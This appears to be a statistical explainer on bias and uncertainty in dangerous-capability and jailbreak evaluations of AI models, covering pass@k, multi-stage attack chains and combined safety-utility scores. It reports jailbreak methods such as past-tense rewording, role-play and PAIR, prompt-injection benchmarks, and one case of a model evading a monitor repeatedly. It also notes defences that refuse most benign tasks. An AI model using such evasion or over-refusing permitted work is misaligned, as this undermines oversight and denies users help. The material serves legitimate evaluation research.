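# Bias and uncertainty when a few dangerous-capability trials feed a nonlinear aggregate score

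## How a few trials become one score, and why the score is biased

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can do something that could lead to serious harm, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Related tests measure how often an attacker can get a model to ignore its safeguards. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results help determine who may use a model and with what protections.

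A dangerous-capability evaluation covers many tasks, many attacks or several stages of one attack, and readers usually want a single figure. Evaluators therefore combine the separate results, called components, into an aggregate score by a stated rule. If the rule is a plain or weighted average, component estimates that are correct on average give a score that is correct on average. Most other rules make the score too high or too low on average, even with the same estimates, and the error grows as the number of runs per task shrinks. Published evaluations in 2026 often use three, five or ten runs per task.

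### Trials, success rates and chance

A trial is one independent run of a model on a task, or of an attack on a model, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure. The success rate, p, is the true probability that a trial succeeds. When the trial is an attempt to make a model behave harmfully, evaluators call this the attack success rate. Evaluators can't observe p directly. They see only the observed success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of trials, n.

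Repeated trials of the same model can give different results because models behave randomly. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes this variation to how a model samples its words, the hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. They found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model's output most repeatable.

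If the trials are independent and share one success rate, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. With a true rate of 0.1 and five trials, the evaluator will see no success in 59% of evaluations, one success in 33%, two in 7%, and three or more in just under 1%. No single evaluation can give an observed rate of 0.1, because the observed rate moves in steps of 0.2, but over many repetitions the observed rates average 0.1. The bias of an estimate is its average over repeated evaluations minus the true value, so the observed success rate has a bias of zero.

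The standard error of the observed success rate, which is its typical spread over repeated evaluations, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials. For a true rate of 0.1 and five trials, the standard error is 0.134, larger than the rate itself. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

Evaluators usually express noise as an interval. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method meant to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated evaluations, typically 95%. Coverage is the share of evaluations in which the interval actually contains the true value, and it can be much lower than stated when there are few trials. The textbook interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the observed rate. With five trials and a true rate of 0.1, it contains the true rate only 40% of the time, because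 an evaluation with no successes gives an interval of zero width. A credible interval comes from a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior belief about the rate and updates it on the data. The interval contains a stated share of the updated probability.

### Why the trials are few

Cost is one reason evaluators run few trials. In a modern cyber evaluation, the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results for hours, and the evaluator pays for every token (a fragment of text) the model reads or writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a reliable estimate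 needs many tasks and several runs of each. AISI acknowledges that its own samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

Longer runs also leave fewer resources for repeat runs. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI gave three older models an average of 15 runs each at up to 10 million tokens, but only five at up to 100 million. Newer models had about ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The gap is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, so judging by these counts alone, chance could explain it.

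Costs rise steeply for the strongest models on the hardest tasks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scores progress with 16 "flags", from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Each model had three runs per flaw and setting, with up to 300 turns per run. A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average, and $299 in a setting where the test software coached the model.

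Anthropic used the same benchmark in its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It ran five trials per flaw in each of two settings, for a total of 410 runs. At Mythos Preview's prices, those runs would cost about $100,000. Halving the standard errors would take four times as many runs, which would cost about $400,000.

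Firefox 147, an evaluation in which the model starts from one of 50 categories of browser crash and tries to build a working exploit, also uses five trials per item. In safeguard tests, skilled attackers' time further limits the number of trials. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, attacked Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and found 11 candidate breaks on four tasks. Anthropic also runs an automated attacker eight times per model, with up to 400 calls to the model in each run.

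### From several rates to one number

A small set of trials can support quite different summaries. From its ExploitBench runs Anthropic draws three:

- the mean number of flags per trial, which was 11.80 out of 16 in the plain setting and 12.61 when the software urged the model to keep trying;
- "Cap%", the share of available flags that the model captured on each flaw over three trials picked at random from the five, averaged over flaws;
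- the number of runs that ended in full code execution, 222 of 410.

The mean and the count are averages over runs. Cap% appears to follow the convention of Lee and Brumley, whose headline figure credits a flag if any of three runs captured it. This makes it a maximum over trials, so it depends on how many trials are run. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the plain setting and on 16 with coaching. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) pools the two settings and reports 21, because a flaw then counts if any of six runs succeeded. Each figure fairly measures what that many runs achieve, but probably underestimates the model's ceiling, because an attacker can keep trying.

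In the Firefox results, Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 245 of 250 trials, but this pooled count doesn't show how the five failures were spread across crash categories. The share of categories in which the model succeeded every time could be anywhere from 90%, if each failure was in a different category, to 98%, if all five were in the same one. The cut-off for success matters even more. Claude Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52.4% of trials and the older Mythos 5 in 88.4%, a gap of 36 points. If every trial that got at least as far as control of a processor register counts as a success, the figures are 87.2% and 90.0%, a gap of 2.8 points.

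The table lists the main rules for combining the success rates of two components, a and b, into one score. Its last column is about the plug-in score, which an evaluator gets by putting observed success rates into the rule as if they were the true ones.

| Rule | Formula | What it measures | Plug-in score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (a + b)/2 | Typical success | Correct |
| Harmonic mean | 2ab/(a + b) | Success across the board, with a heavy penalty for one weak component | Too low |
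| Minimum | The smaller of a and b | The weakest link | Too low |
| Maximum | The larger of a and b | The best attack | Too high |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − a)^k | At least one success in k trials | Too low for k above 1 |
| Product | a × b | Success at every stage | Correct if each rate has its own independent trials; too high if one observed rate enters repeatedly, as in pass^k = a^k, the probability that all k trials succeed |
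| Threshold | "Crossed" if a reaches a fixed value | Whether a capability has passed a set level | Too high or too low, depending on which side the true rate lies |

### Why a curved rule misses on average

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the probability that a model succeeds twice in a row, p², and the true success rate p is 0.5, so the correct score is 0.25. With two trials, the observed rate is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Squaring these rates gives 0, 0.25 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.375. The score is therefore 50% too high on average, even though the observed rate is correct on average. The errors don't cancel because overestimating the rate by 0.5 adds 0.75 to the score, while underestimating it by 0.5 subtracts only 0.25.

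This bias follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function (one that curves upward) of a noisy quantity is at least the function's value at the quantity's average. For a concave function, which curves downward, it is at most that value. The two are equal only if the function is straight over the range of the noise. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) reports that the plug-in version of pass^k is biased upward, while that of pass@k, averaged over all values up to k, is biased downward. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirms the bias of plug-in pass@k by simulation. It also uses pass@k for attacks, as the probability that at least one of k attempts gets past a model's safeguards.

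The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Write p̂ for the observed rate and f for the rule. Close to the true rate, a smooth curve looks like a parabola:

f(p̂) ≈ f(p) + f′(p)(p̂ − p) + ½ f″(p)(p̂ − p)²

Here f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ its curvature, meaning the rate at which the slope changes. Now average both sides over repeated evaluations. The slope term vanishes, because p̂ − p averages zero. The squared error averages p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error. What remains is

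bias ≈ ½ × f″(p) × p(1 − p)/n

The curvature of p² is 2 everywhere. With p = 0.5 and two trials, the formula gives ½ × 2 × 0.125 = 0.125, which is exactly the gap between 0.375 and 0.25. If a score has several components with separate trials, the formula adds one such term for each component, using that component's curvature and trial count. Statisticians call this expansion the second-order delta method. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to benchmark scores corrected for an AI grader's mistakes. The bias there contains q(1 − q)/m, where q is one of the grader's accuracy rates and m is the number of calibration items used to estimate it.

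Doubling the number of trials halves this bias but reduces the standard error by only about 30%. With many trials, the standard error of any single score is therefore larger than its bias, but with only five trials both can be large.

The running example is an aggregate score with two components. The first has a success rate of 0.9, which the evaluator knows exactly. The second has a true success rate of 0.1, which the evaluator estimates from five trials. The components could be the stages of a two-stage attack, where the first stage takes few resources to test and the second takes a great many.

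Take the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two rates. Its true value is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30. In 59% of evaluations the costly component shows no success and the plug-in score is 0. In another 33% it shows one success and the score is 0.42. No possible result lies near 0.30. The average over all outcomes is 0.189, a bias of −0.111, and the standard error is 0.233. (The harmonic mean of the same pair is truly 0.18 and averages about 0.154.)

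The approximate formula gives a bias of −0.068 here, which understates the true bias by more than a third. A parabola fits a square root poorly near zero, and with five trials the observed rate varies well beyond the range where the two curves agree. With 50 trials the formula gives −0.007 and the exact figure is −0.008. The formula is a good guide to the bias's direction and a fair guide to its size once more than a handful of successes are expected, which is often not the case for dangerous capabilities.

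The minimum and maximum need separate treatment because they have a corner where the components are equal, instead of a smooth bend. Jensen's inequality still gives the direction of the bias, which is downward for the minimum and upward for the maximum. If two attacks each succeed half of the time, the true minimum and maximum are both 0.5. With one trial per attack, the smaller observed rate is 1 only if both succeed, so the minimum averages 0.25, and the maximum averages 0.75. The bias nearly disappears when the components are far apart. In the running example, the minimum has almost no bias because five trials almost never put the weak component's observed rate above 0.9.

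### When the error hides danger and when it exaggerates it

A score that is too low may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the score measures. For exploit success, a high score means danger. An evaluator who summarises a multi-stage attack by its weakest stage, or by the harmonic mean of its stages, will on average understate the model's capability. Taking the maximum biases the score upward. Someone who tries several attacks on a model a few times each and reports the highest observed success rate will tend to overstate the danger from the best of those attacks, because luck in the trials helps determine which attack scores highest.

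On other scales, a higher score means a safer model. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests when tested without a system prompt. This figure is an average over prompts, so the aggregation rule adds no bias. If an evaluator instead took the lowest rate among the test's 16 policy areas, the score would again be too low on average, but here that would make the model look less safe than it is.

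Reversing a scale so that high values mean safety instead of danger changes the direction of the bias, but does not by itself make the score more cautious. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 0.1, the evaluator runs five trials, and an attacker will try twice. The chance of at least one success is 0.19, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.172. The chance that the model withstands both attempts is 0.81, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.828. The first estimate is too low on average and the second too high, so both make the model look safer than it is. Whether a biased score is cautious therefore depends on both the shape of the rule and what a high value means.

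### Why more tasks do not help

Evaluators who can run only a few trials per task often rely on having many tasks to make the score accurate. This works for a plain average of success rates, which is unbiased. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of this average into a part from differences between tasks and a part from the randomness of runs on the same task. Both parts shrink in inverse proportion to the number of tasks.

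A curved rule applied within each task behaves differently. Every task's score then has its own bias, and if the biases share a direction, averaging preserves them. Imagine a benchmark on which every task has the two components of the running example and the evaluator averages the geometric means:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Bias of the average | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
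| 10 | 5 | −0.111 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 5 | −0.111 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 5 | −0.111 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 50 | −0.008 | 0.022 |

With 1,000 tasks the evaluator would publish a score of about 0.19 with a margin of 0.014 either way, and the true value of 0.30 would be nowhere near it. Spending 500 trials on 10 tasks gives roughly the same standard error as spending them on 100 and removes most of the bias. (The tasks here are all alike. Where they differ, a small set also carries the risk of being unrepresentative.)

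*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) gives the general theory for two-level calculations, in which each term of an outer average depends on an inner average with its own random samples. Here, tasks are the outer level and trials the inner one. For smooth rules, the paper's bound on the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) has two leading parts. The first is a variance divided by the number of tasks. The second is the square of the earlier bias formula, which is half the maximum curvature times the trial variance, divided by the number of trials per task. This second part does not depend on the number of tasks. Linear rules avoid this bias because the two levels reduce to one ordinary average.

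The same split appears in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off* (2022), a study of sensitivity analysis for random simulations. *Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020) explains that halving the overall error of a nested estimate takes four times as many outer samples and twice as many inner ones. That is eight times the work, compared with four times for a plain average.

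Results from real benchmarks support this. Tironi and colleagues took records with 80 trials per task, kept five, and used plug-in scores to estimate what would happen over 60 trials. The average error was 12.9 percentage points on a collection of 30 competition mathematics tasks and 13.7 on 3,600 graduate-level science questions. The comparison is loose because the models and the difficulty of the questions differed between the two sets, but the error was no smaller with 120 times as many tasks.

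More tasks do reduce the bias if the evaluator first pools the trials into one rate per component and then applies the rule once. But the evaluator is then estimating a different quantity, the score at the average success rate rather than the average score across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population of tasks in which three quarters have a success rate of 0.2 and one quarter a rate of 0.8, for an average of 0.35. Squaring that average gives about 0.12. The true chance of succeeding twice in a row on a task drawn from this population is 0.19, because most of the double successes come from the easy quarter.

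## Best-of-k scores and chains of stages

The chance of succeeding twice in a row is pass^k with k = 2. In general, pass^k is the probability that all k trials succeed, p^k, and pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of p = 0.1 and k = 5 trials, pass@5 is 0.41 and pass^5 is 0.00001.

### Which question each score answers

pass@k suits threats where one success is enough and failures cost the attacker little. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dangerous recipe can ask again after a refusal, and someone building an exploit on their own computer can throw away the versions that crash. pass^k suits threats where one failure ends the attempt, for example when a model has to slip past a monitor on every one of k occasions.

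pass^k can also measure how reliably a safeguard holds. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, tested whether AI agents keep to a security policy when attackers plant instructions in documents and tools. A trial counts as a success if the agent breaks no rule, so pass^k is the chance that the agent holds out k times in a row. This equals one minus the attacker's pass@k. In the benchmark's interactive setting, attacks succeeded in 41.1% of trials. If that rate applied to every task, an agent would withstand five attempts in a row only 7% of the time. (Tasks with differing rates and the same average would give a higher figure.)

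Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider both pass@k, an optimistic bound on an agent's performance, and pass^k, a pessimistic one. For a dangerous capability, pass@k is the worrying bound. Both scores describe repeats of the same attempt, not the choice of the strongest of several attacks.

### The plug-in error and its exact correction

Suppose the true success rate is 0.1 and the evaluator runs five trials to estimate pass@5. The true pass@5 is 0.41, but the plug-in score, 1 − (1 − p̂)^5, averages only 0.30. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the standard correction for this bias.

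The correction comes from a counting argument. Pick any k of the n trials without looking at the results. They are k independent trials, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. An evaluator who wrote down 1 if they all failed and 0 otherwise would have an unbiased estimate of that probability, though a very noisy one. Repeating this for every possible group of k trials and averaging the answers keeps the estimate unbiased and uses all the data. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If c trials succeeded, C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Therefore

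unbiased pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

unbiased pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

With two successes in five trials and k = 2, the trials form ten pairs: three with two failures, one with two successes and six with one of each. The unbiased estimates are therefore 0.7 for pass@2 and 0.1 for pass^2, while the plug-in scores are 0.64 and 0.16. The plug-in calculation is biased because it in effect draws trials with replacement. It can draw the same trial twice, which always gives two matching outcomes, so it overestimates both the probability that all k trials fail and the probability that all k succeed.

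*Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives an equivalent formula for estimating p^k and notes that this estimator has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. Aleksandrov and colleagues use it with five runs per task.

Both formulas require n to be a count of independent trials. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the mistake of running a coding agent once and entering the number of software tests as n and the number passed as c. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although both made one attempt and passed 40% of their tests. In a simulated benchmark with eight runs per task, this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct ones were 0.00 to 0.12. The simulation does not show how common the mistake is. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would make the same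 mistake by treating the stages reached within one run as separate trials.

A milder problem arises when a system plans several solutions together, because the attempts depend on one another. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) applies the formula to such a system and acknowledges that the result may be slightly biased.

### When the number of trials equals k

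If the evaluator runs exactly k trials, there is only one group of k, so the unbiased pass@k estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1. The table shows the possible results for a true success rate of 0.1, with five trials and k equal to 5.

| Successes | Probability | Plug-in pass@5 | Unbiased pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 0.99 | 1 |
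| Average | | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The unbiased score is right on average but has a standard error of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for the plug-in score. For a single task, the plug-in score is usually closer to the truth despite its bias. Averaging over tasks reduces the noise but not the bias, so with tasks like this one, the unbiased score has the smaller typical error for nine or more tasks. Over 100 tasks, the unbiased score has a standard error of 0.05, while the plug-in score is still 0.11 too low.

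Running more than k trials makes the estimate much more precise. With ten trials and k still equal to 5, the standard error for one task falls to 0.33, and the unbiased estimates for zero, one, two and three successes are 0, 0.5, 0.78 and 0.92.

Many published best-of-k results, such as Lee and Brumley's for ExploitBench, use exactly k trials. The resulting score is unbiased, but it counts a task the model solved once in three runs the same as one it solved every time, so readers can't tell a lucky success from a dependable capability.

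### Why exact correction works only for polynomials

An estimator based on n trials assigns some value, t(c), to each possible number of successes c. Its average over repeated evaluations is

t(0) × P(0 successes) + t(1) × P(1 success) + … + t(n) × P(n successes)

The probability of c successes is C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. The average is therefore also a polynomial in p, of degree at most n, whatever values the evaluator chooses for t. If the score isn't such a polynomial, no estimator based on n trials can be right on average for every true success rate.

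The converse also holds, because the n + 1 probability terms can be combined to produce any polynomial of degree n or less. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, proves both directions and credits the result to the mathematician Paul Halmos in 1946. Each polynomial can be produced by only one combination of the terms. So when n equals k, the all-or-nothing estimate is the only unbiased one based solely on the number of successes, and any formula that gives a graded answer from that number is biased.

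pass@k and pass^k are polynomials of degree k, so exact correction works if the evaluator runs at least k trials. It also works for a product of rates that each have their own trials. It fails for most other rules:

- A harmonic mean involves dividing by a sum of rates, which no polynomial can reproduce. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (2016) discusses a similar textbook case, the odds p/(1 − p).
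- A minimum or maximum has a corner where two rates are equal, and polynomials are smooth. *V-ECE* uses this argument to show that the distance between p and 0.5 has no unbiased estimator.
- A threshold rule jumps from "not crossed" to "crossed", and polynomials have no jumps.

For these rules, an evaluator with a fixed number of trials can reduce the bias but can't remove it for every true rate.

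### When the mean and pass@3 disagree

Even without bias, the choice of which score to report can change which of two systems looks more dangerous. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives a hypothetical case with two sets of three problems. The success rates are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first set and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 in the second. With one attempt per problem, the expected share of problems solved is 53% in the first set and 13% in the second. With 20 attempts per problem, the second set leads by 84% to 67%, because repetition does little for a problem with a success rate of 0.001.

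Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found such a reversal in real attack data. They tested whether harnesses, the software and instructions that connect a language model to scientific databases and tools, weaken the model's safeguards. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five harnesses. Three of their attack methods used a single message: the plain request, a role-play version and a version reworded in the past tense. They ran three trials of each request per method, and three AI judges scored the answers. The mean attack success rate is the share of all 150 trials that produced a harmful answer, while pass@3 is the share of the 50 requests that produced at least one.

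The reversal came with GPT-5.6-Luna and the past-tense wording:

| System | Mean attack success rate | pass@3 | Harmful answers | Requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.7% | 36% | 40 of 150 | 18 of 50 |
| Model in the STELLA harness | 22.7% | 40% | 34 of 150 | 20 of 50 |

The model alone gave more harmful answers, but they were concentrated on fewer requests. Neither gap is firm evidence of a real difference, because the means differ by about one standard error and the pass@3 scores by two requests. Still, the mean and pass@3 move in opposite directions in six of the paper's 60 single-message comparisons, including this one, and in all six the harness lowers the mean and raises pass@3.

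More often the two scores change in the same direction but by different amounts. With GPT-5.2 and plain requests, a harness called DrugAgent raised the mean by 48.7 points, from 1.3% to 50.0%, and pass@3 by 70 points, from 2% to 72%.

The study's fourth method, PAIR, is adaptive and rewrites each request based on the model's earlier replies. Independent trials were a poor guide to its success. Against GPT-5.5 in the CACTUS harness, the best single-message method had a pass@3 of 24%, while PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests. Against GPT-5.5 alone, the best single-message method did better, with 26% to PAIR's 2%. Lee and colleagues ran only one PAIR search per request because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much its results vary between searches.

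### Predicting more attempts than the evaluator ran

A determined attacker may try hundreds or thousands of times, while the evaluator has five trials. For k = 1,000, the unbiased formula is undefined because five trials contain no groups of 1,000, so its denominator, C(n, k), is zero. By the polynomial rule, no other unbiased estimator exists either, since pass@1,000 has degree 1,000. The plug-in score can still be computed, but it is useless because it is 0 if the model never succeeded and practically 1 if it succeeded even once.

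Any prediction therefore needs an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. The table compares three hypothetical benchmarks, each with a mean success rate of 0.1. In the second and third, the rates follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that set its shape.

| Success rates across tasks | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
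| Moderate spread (parameters 1 and 9) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Mostly near 0, a few near 1 (parameters 0.1 and 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

After 100 attempts, the results depend almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates close to zero, which are the hardest rates to estimate from a few trials.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared ways of making the prediction. The most common one estimates pass@k for each k up to the number of trials, plots the logarithms of pass@k and k, and extends a straight line. They identify several flaws in it:

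- The points on the plot come from the same trials, so they aren't independent. For a single task with both successes and failures, any one of the estimates determines all the others.
- The points have different amounts of noise, but the fit gives them equal weight.
- Some benchmarks don't follow a straight line at all, and others do so only at values of k beyond the evaluator's data.

The extended line can predict success rates above 100%. An earlier method sorts observed success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to them, but it consistently underestimates pass@k at large k.

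Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and trials, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. Tasks with no successes need no special treatment. The number of trials can also differ between tasks, so the evaluator can run more on the hardest ones. The team tested the methods on existing records with 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They predicted pass@k from a small part of each record and compared the result with the full record. Their method's predictions were the closest across the models and datasets.

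The method still depends on the beta curve describing the tasks well. If it doesn't, the prediction can stay wrong however many trials the evaluator adds. Evaluators also can't detect success rates much below 1 in 10,000 from the records, and such rates could matter for a model with millions of users. The method also assumes that each attempt is independent with a fixed success rate, so it doesn't cover adaptive attacks such as PAIR.

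### Chains of stages

Many attacks need a series of different successes, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and then spreading through a network. The probability of completing the whole chain is always

P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Evaluators often test the stages separately and multiply the observed rates. If each rate has its own trials, the result is an unbiased estimate of the product of the true stage rates. The product of the true rates equals the end-to-end success rate provided that every successful route passes through all the stages in order, and that the test of each later stage starts from the situations the model would reach by itself, in the same proportions.

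Dependence between stages breaks the second condition. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two stages with probability 0.9 on half of its targets and 0.1 on the other half. If each stage is tested separately on a mix of these targets, its success rate is 0.5, and the product is 0.25. The true end-to-end rate is 0.41, because a model that passes the first stage on a target will probably pass the second as well. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which one hidden factor decides both stages. If that factor is favourable with probability r, each stage has a success rate of r when tested from a fresh start, and the end-to-end rate is also r, not r². When r is 0.1, the product is 0.01, a tenth of the true rate.

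The error can also go the other way. If a model tends to pass the first stage by a method that alerts the defenders, the second stage becomes harder than it is when tested from a clean starting point. More trials won't correct either error, since they only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

### Milestones and expert help

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for tasks that a model almost never completes. The milestone method divides a task into ordered steps, starts the model from a prepared state at each step, and multiplies the success rates. The original version combined the rates with a Bayesian calculation. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues later concluded in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that both methods reduce variance but underestimate success.

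The milestone method reduces variance because every trial of a later step provides information about that step, whereas most full runs end before reaching it. If two independent steps each have a success rate of 0.1, the end-to-end rate is 0.01. The standard error is 0.044 with five full runs and 0.026 with five trials of each step, which is still more than twice the true rate. Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones never increase the variance, but their proof uses an approximation that is poor when there are few trials. In this example, the approximation gives a standard error of 0.019 for the milestone method instead of 0.026. The exact variance formula also shows that milestones never increase the variance.

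Højmark and colleagues then tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 trials of each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the model submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the observed end-to-end rate fell within the milestone method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer had to be correct, the observed rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low each time.

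On a task about quantities of freon, the milestone estimate was 56%, but the model reached the right answer in 91% of full runs. Of the seven estimates that missed, two were off by less than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 runs, but others were off by 20 points or more. They missed mainly because models found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. An attacker could do the same, and complex tasks tend to have more such routes.

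The second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks where the model can't pass the milestones. At each step the model writes N possible continuations, ranked by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert picks the first one on the list that seems to make progress. If that continuation is at position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The idea is that a model needing more help is less likely to succeed alone.

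This factor is at most one half, even if every continuation would have worked. Ten trivial steps therefore reduce the estimate to less than 1 in 1,000. In the experiments, which used three expert-guided runs per task, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the real success rates. The model completed a simple number-doubling task in 96% of full runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. Since adding easy steps lowers the estimate without making the task harder, no fixed conversion can turn these scores into accurate probabilities.

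Even accurate stage rates don't determine the risk from a long series of attempts, because that also depends on what the attacker loses after a failure. With k stages that each have a small success rate p, the chance of completing the chain within B attempts is roughly Bp^k if every failure sends the attacker back to the start. If the attacker keeps all progress, it is roughly (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B. (An attempt here means one try at one stage.)

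Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an attacker could make before the risk of completing the chain might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They found a limit of 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if failures erase none. If all four stages share the same success rate, the 40 failures put an upper bound of 8.8% on it at the same confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of completing the chain if each failure erased all progress, and about a 98% chance if progress were kept.

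## Harmonic means and cost per success

An attacker who keeps all progress can retry each stage of a chain until it works. A stage with a success rate of 0.9 takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts on average, and a stage with a rate of 0.1 takes 10. The attacker therefore needs about 11.1 attempts for two successes, or 0.18 successes per attempt. This is the harmonic mean of the two rates, a and b:

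H = 2/(1/a + 1/b) = 2ab/(a + b)

For more components, the harmonic mean is the number of components divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

Evaluators usually choose the harmonic mean for another reason, which is that a strong component can't make up for a weak one. If the stronger rate rises from 0.9 to 1, the plain mean rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the harmonic mean only from 0.180 to 0.182. With two components, the harmonic mean is never below the smaller one and always less than twice as large. (The F1 score for classifiers is a harmonic mean too.)

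### Published scores that combine safety and usefulness

A plain mean of safety and usefulness would give half the maximum score to a model that is perfectly safe but useless because it refuses every request. Several teams use a harmonic mean to avoid this.

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTANTIBODY*, tested a defence against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Their score, SU-HM, combines the share of attacks that fail with the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes:

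SU-HM = 2 × (1 − ASR) × TSR / ((1 − ASR) + TSR)

SU-HM is the harmonic mean of the percentage of attacks stopped and the percentage of tasks completed. On the team's own benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a cut-down version of the defence that stored only the exact wording of past attacks stopped no attacks but completed 99.5% of tasks. A rival defence called MELON stopped 96.2% of attacks but completed only 3.5% of tasks. The plain mean is about 50% for both, but SU-HM is 0.0% for the cut-down defence and works out at 6.8% for MELON.

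Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, define a Helpfulness–Safety score (HS) for AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and benign tasks:

HS = 2 × benign × (1 − harm) / (benign + (1 − harm))

"Benign" and "harm" are the agent's average scores on the two kinds of task. Both allow partial credit, so they aren't strictly success rates. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, adding a guard model called ShieldLM cut the harm score from 77.0% to 0.7%. But HS fell from 36.3 to 24.2 because the benign score also dropped, from about 86% to about 14%, as inferred from the published figures. An arithmetic mean would have been slightly higher with the guard (57) than without it (55).

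Adaptive Safe Context Learning trains a model to look up safety rules only when it needs them. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates this method by combining three percentages: safety (s), compliance with harmless requests (c) and accuracy on reasoning questions (r).

H-avg = 3/(1/s + 1/c + 1/r)

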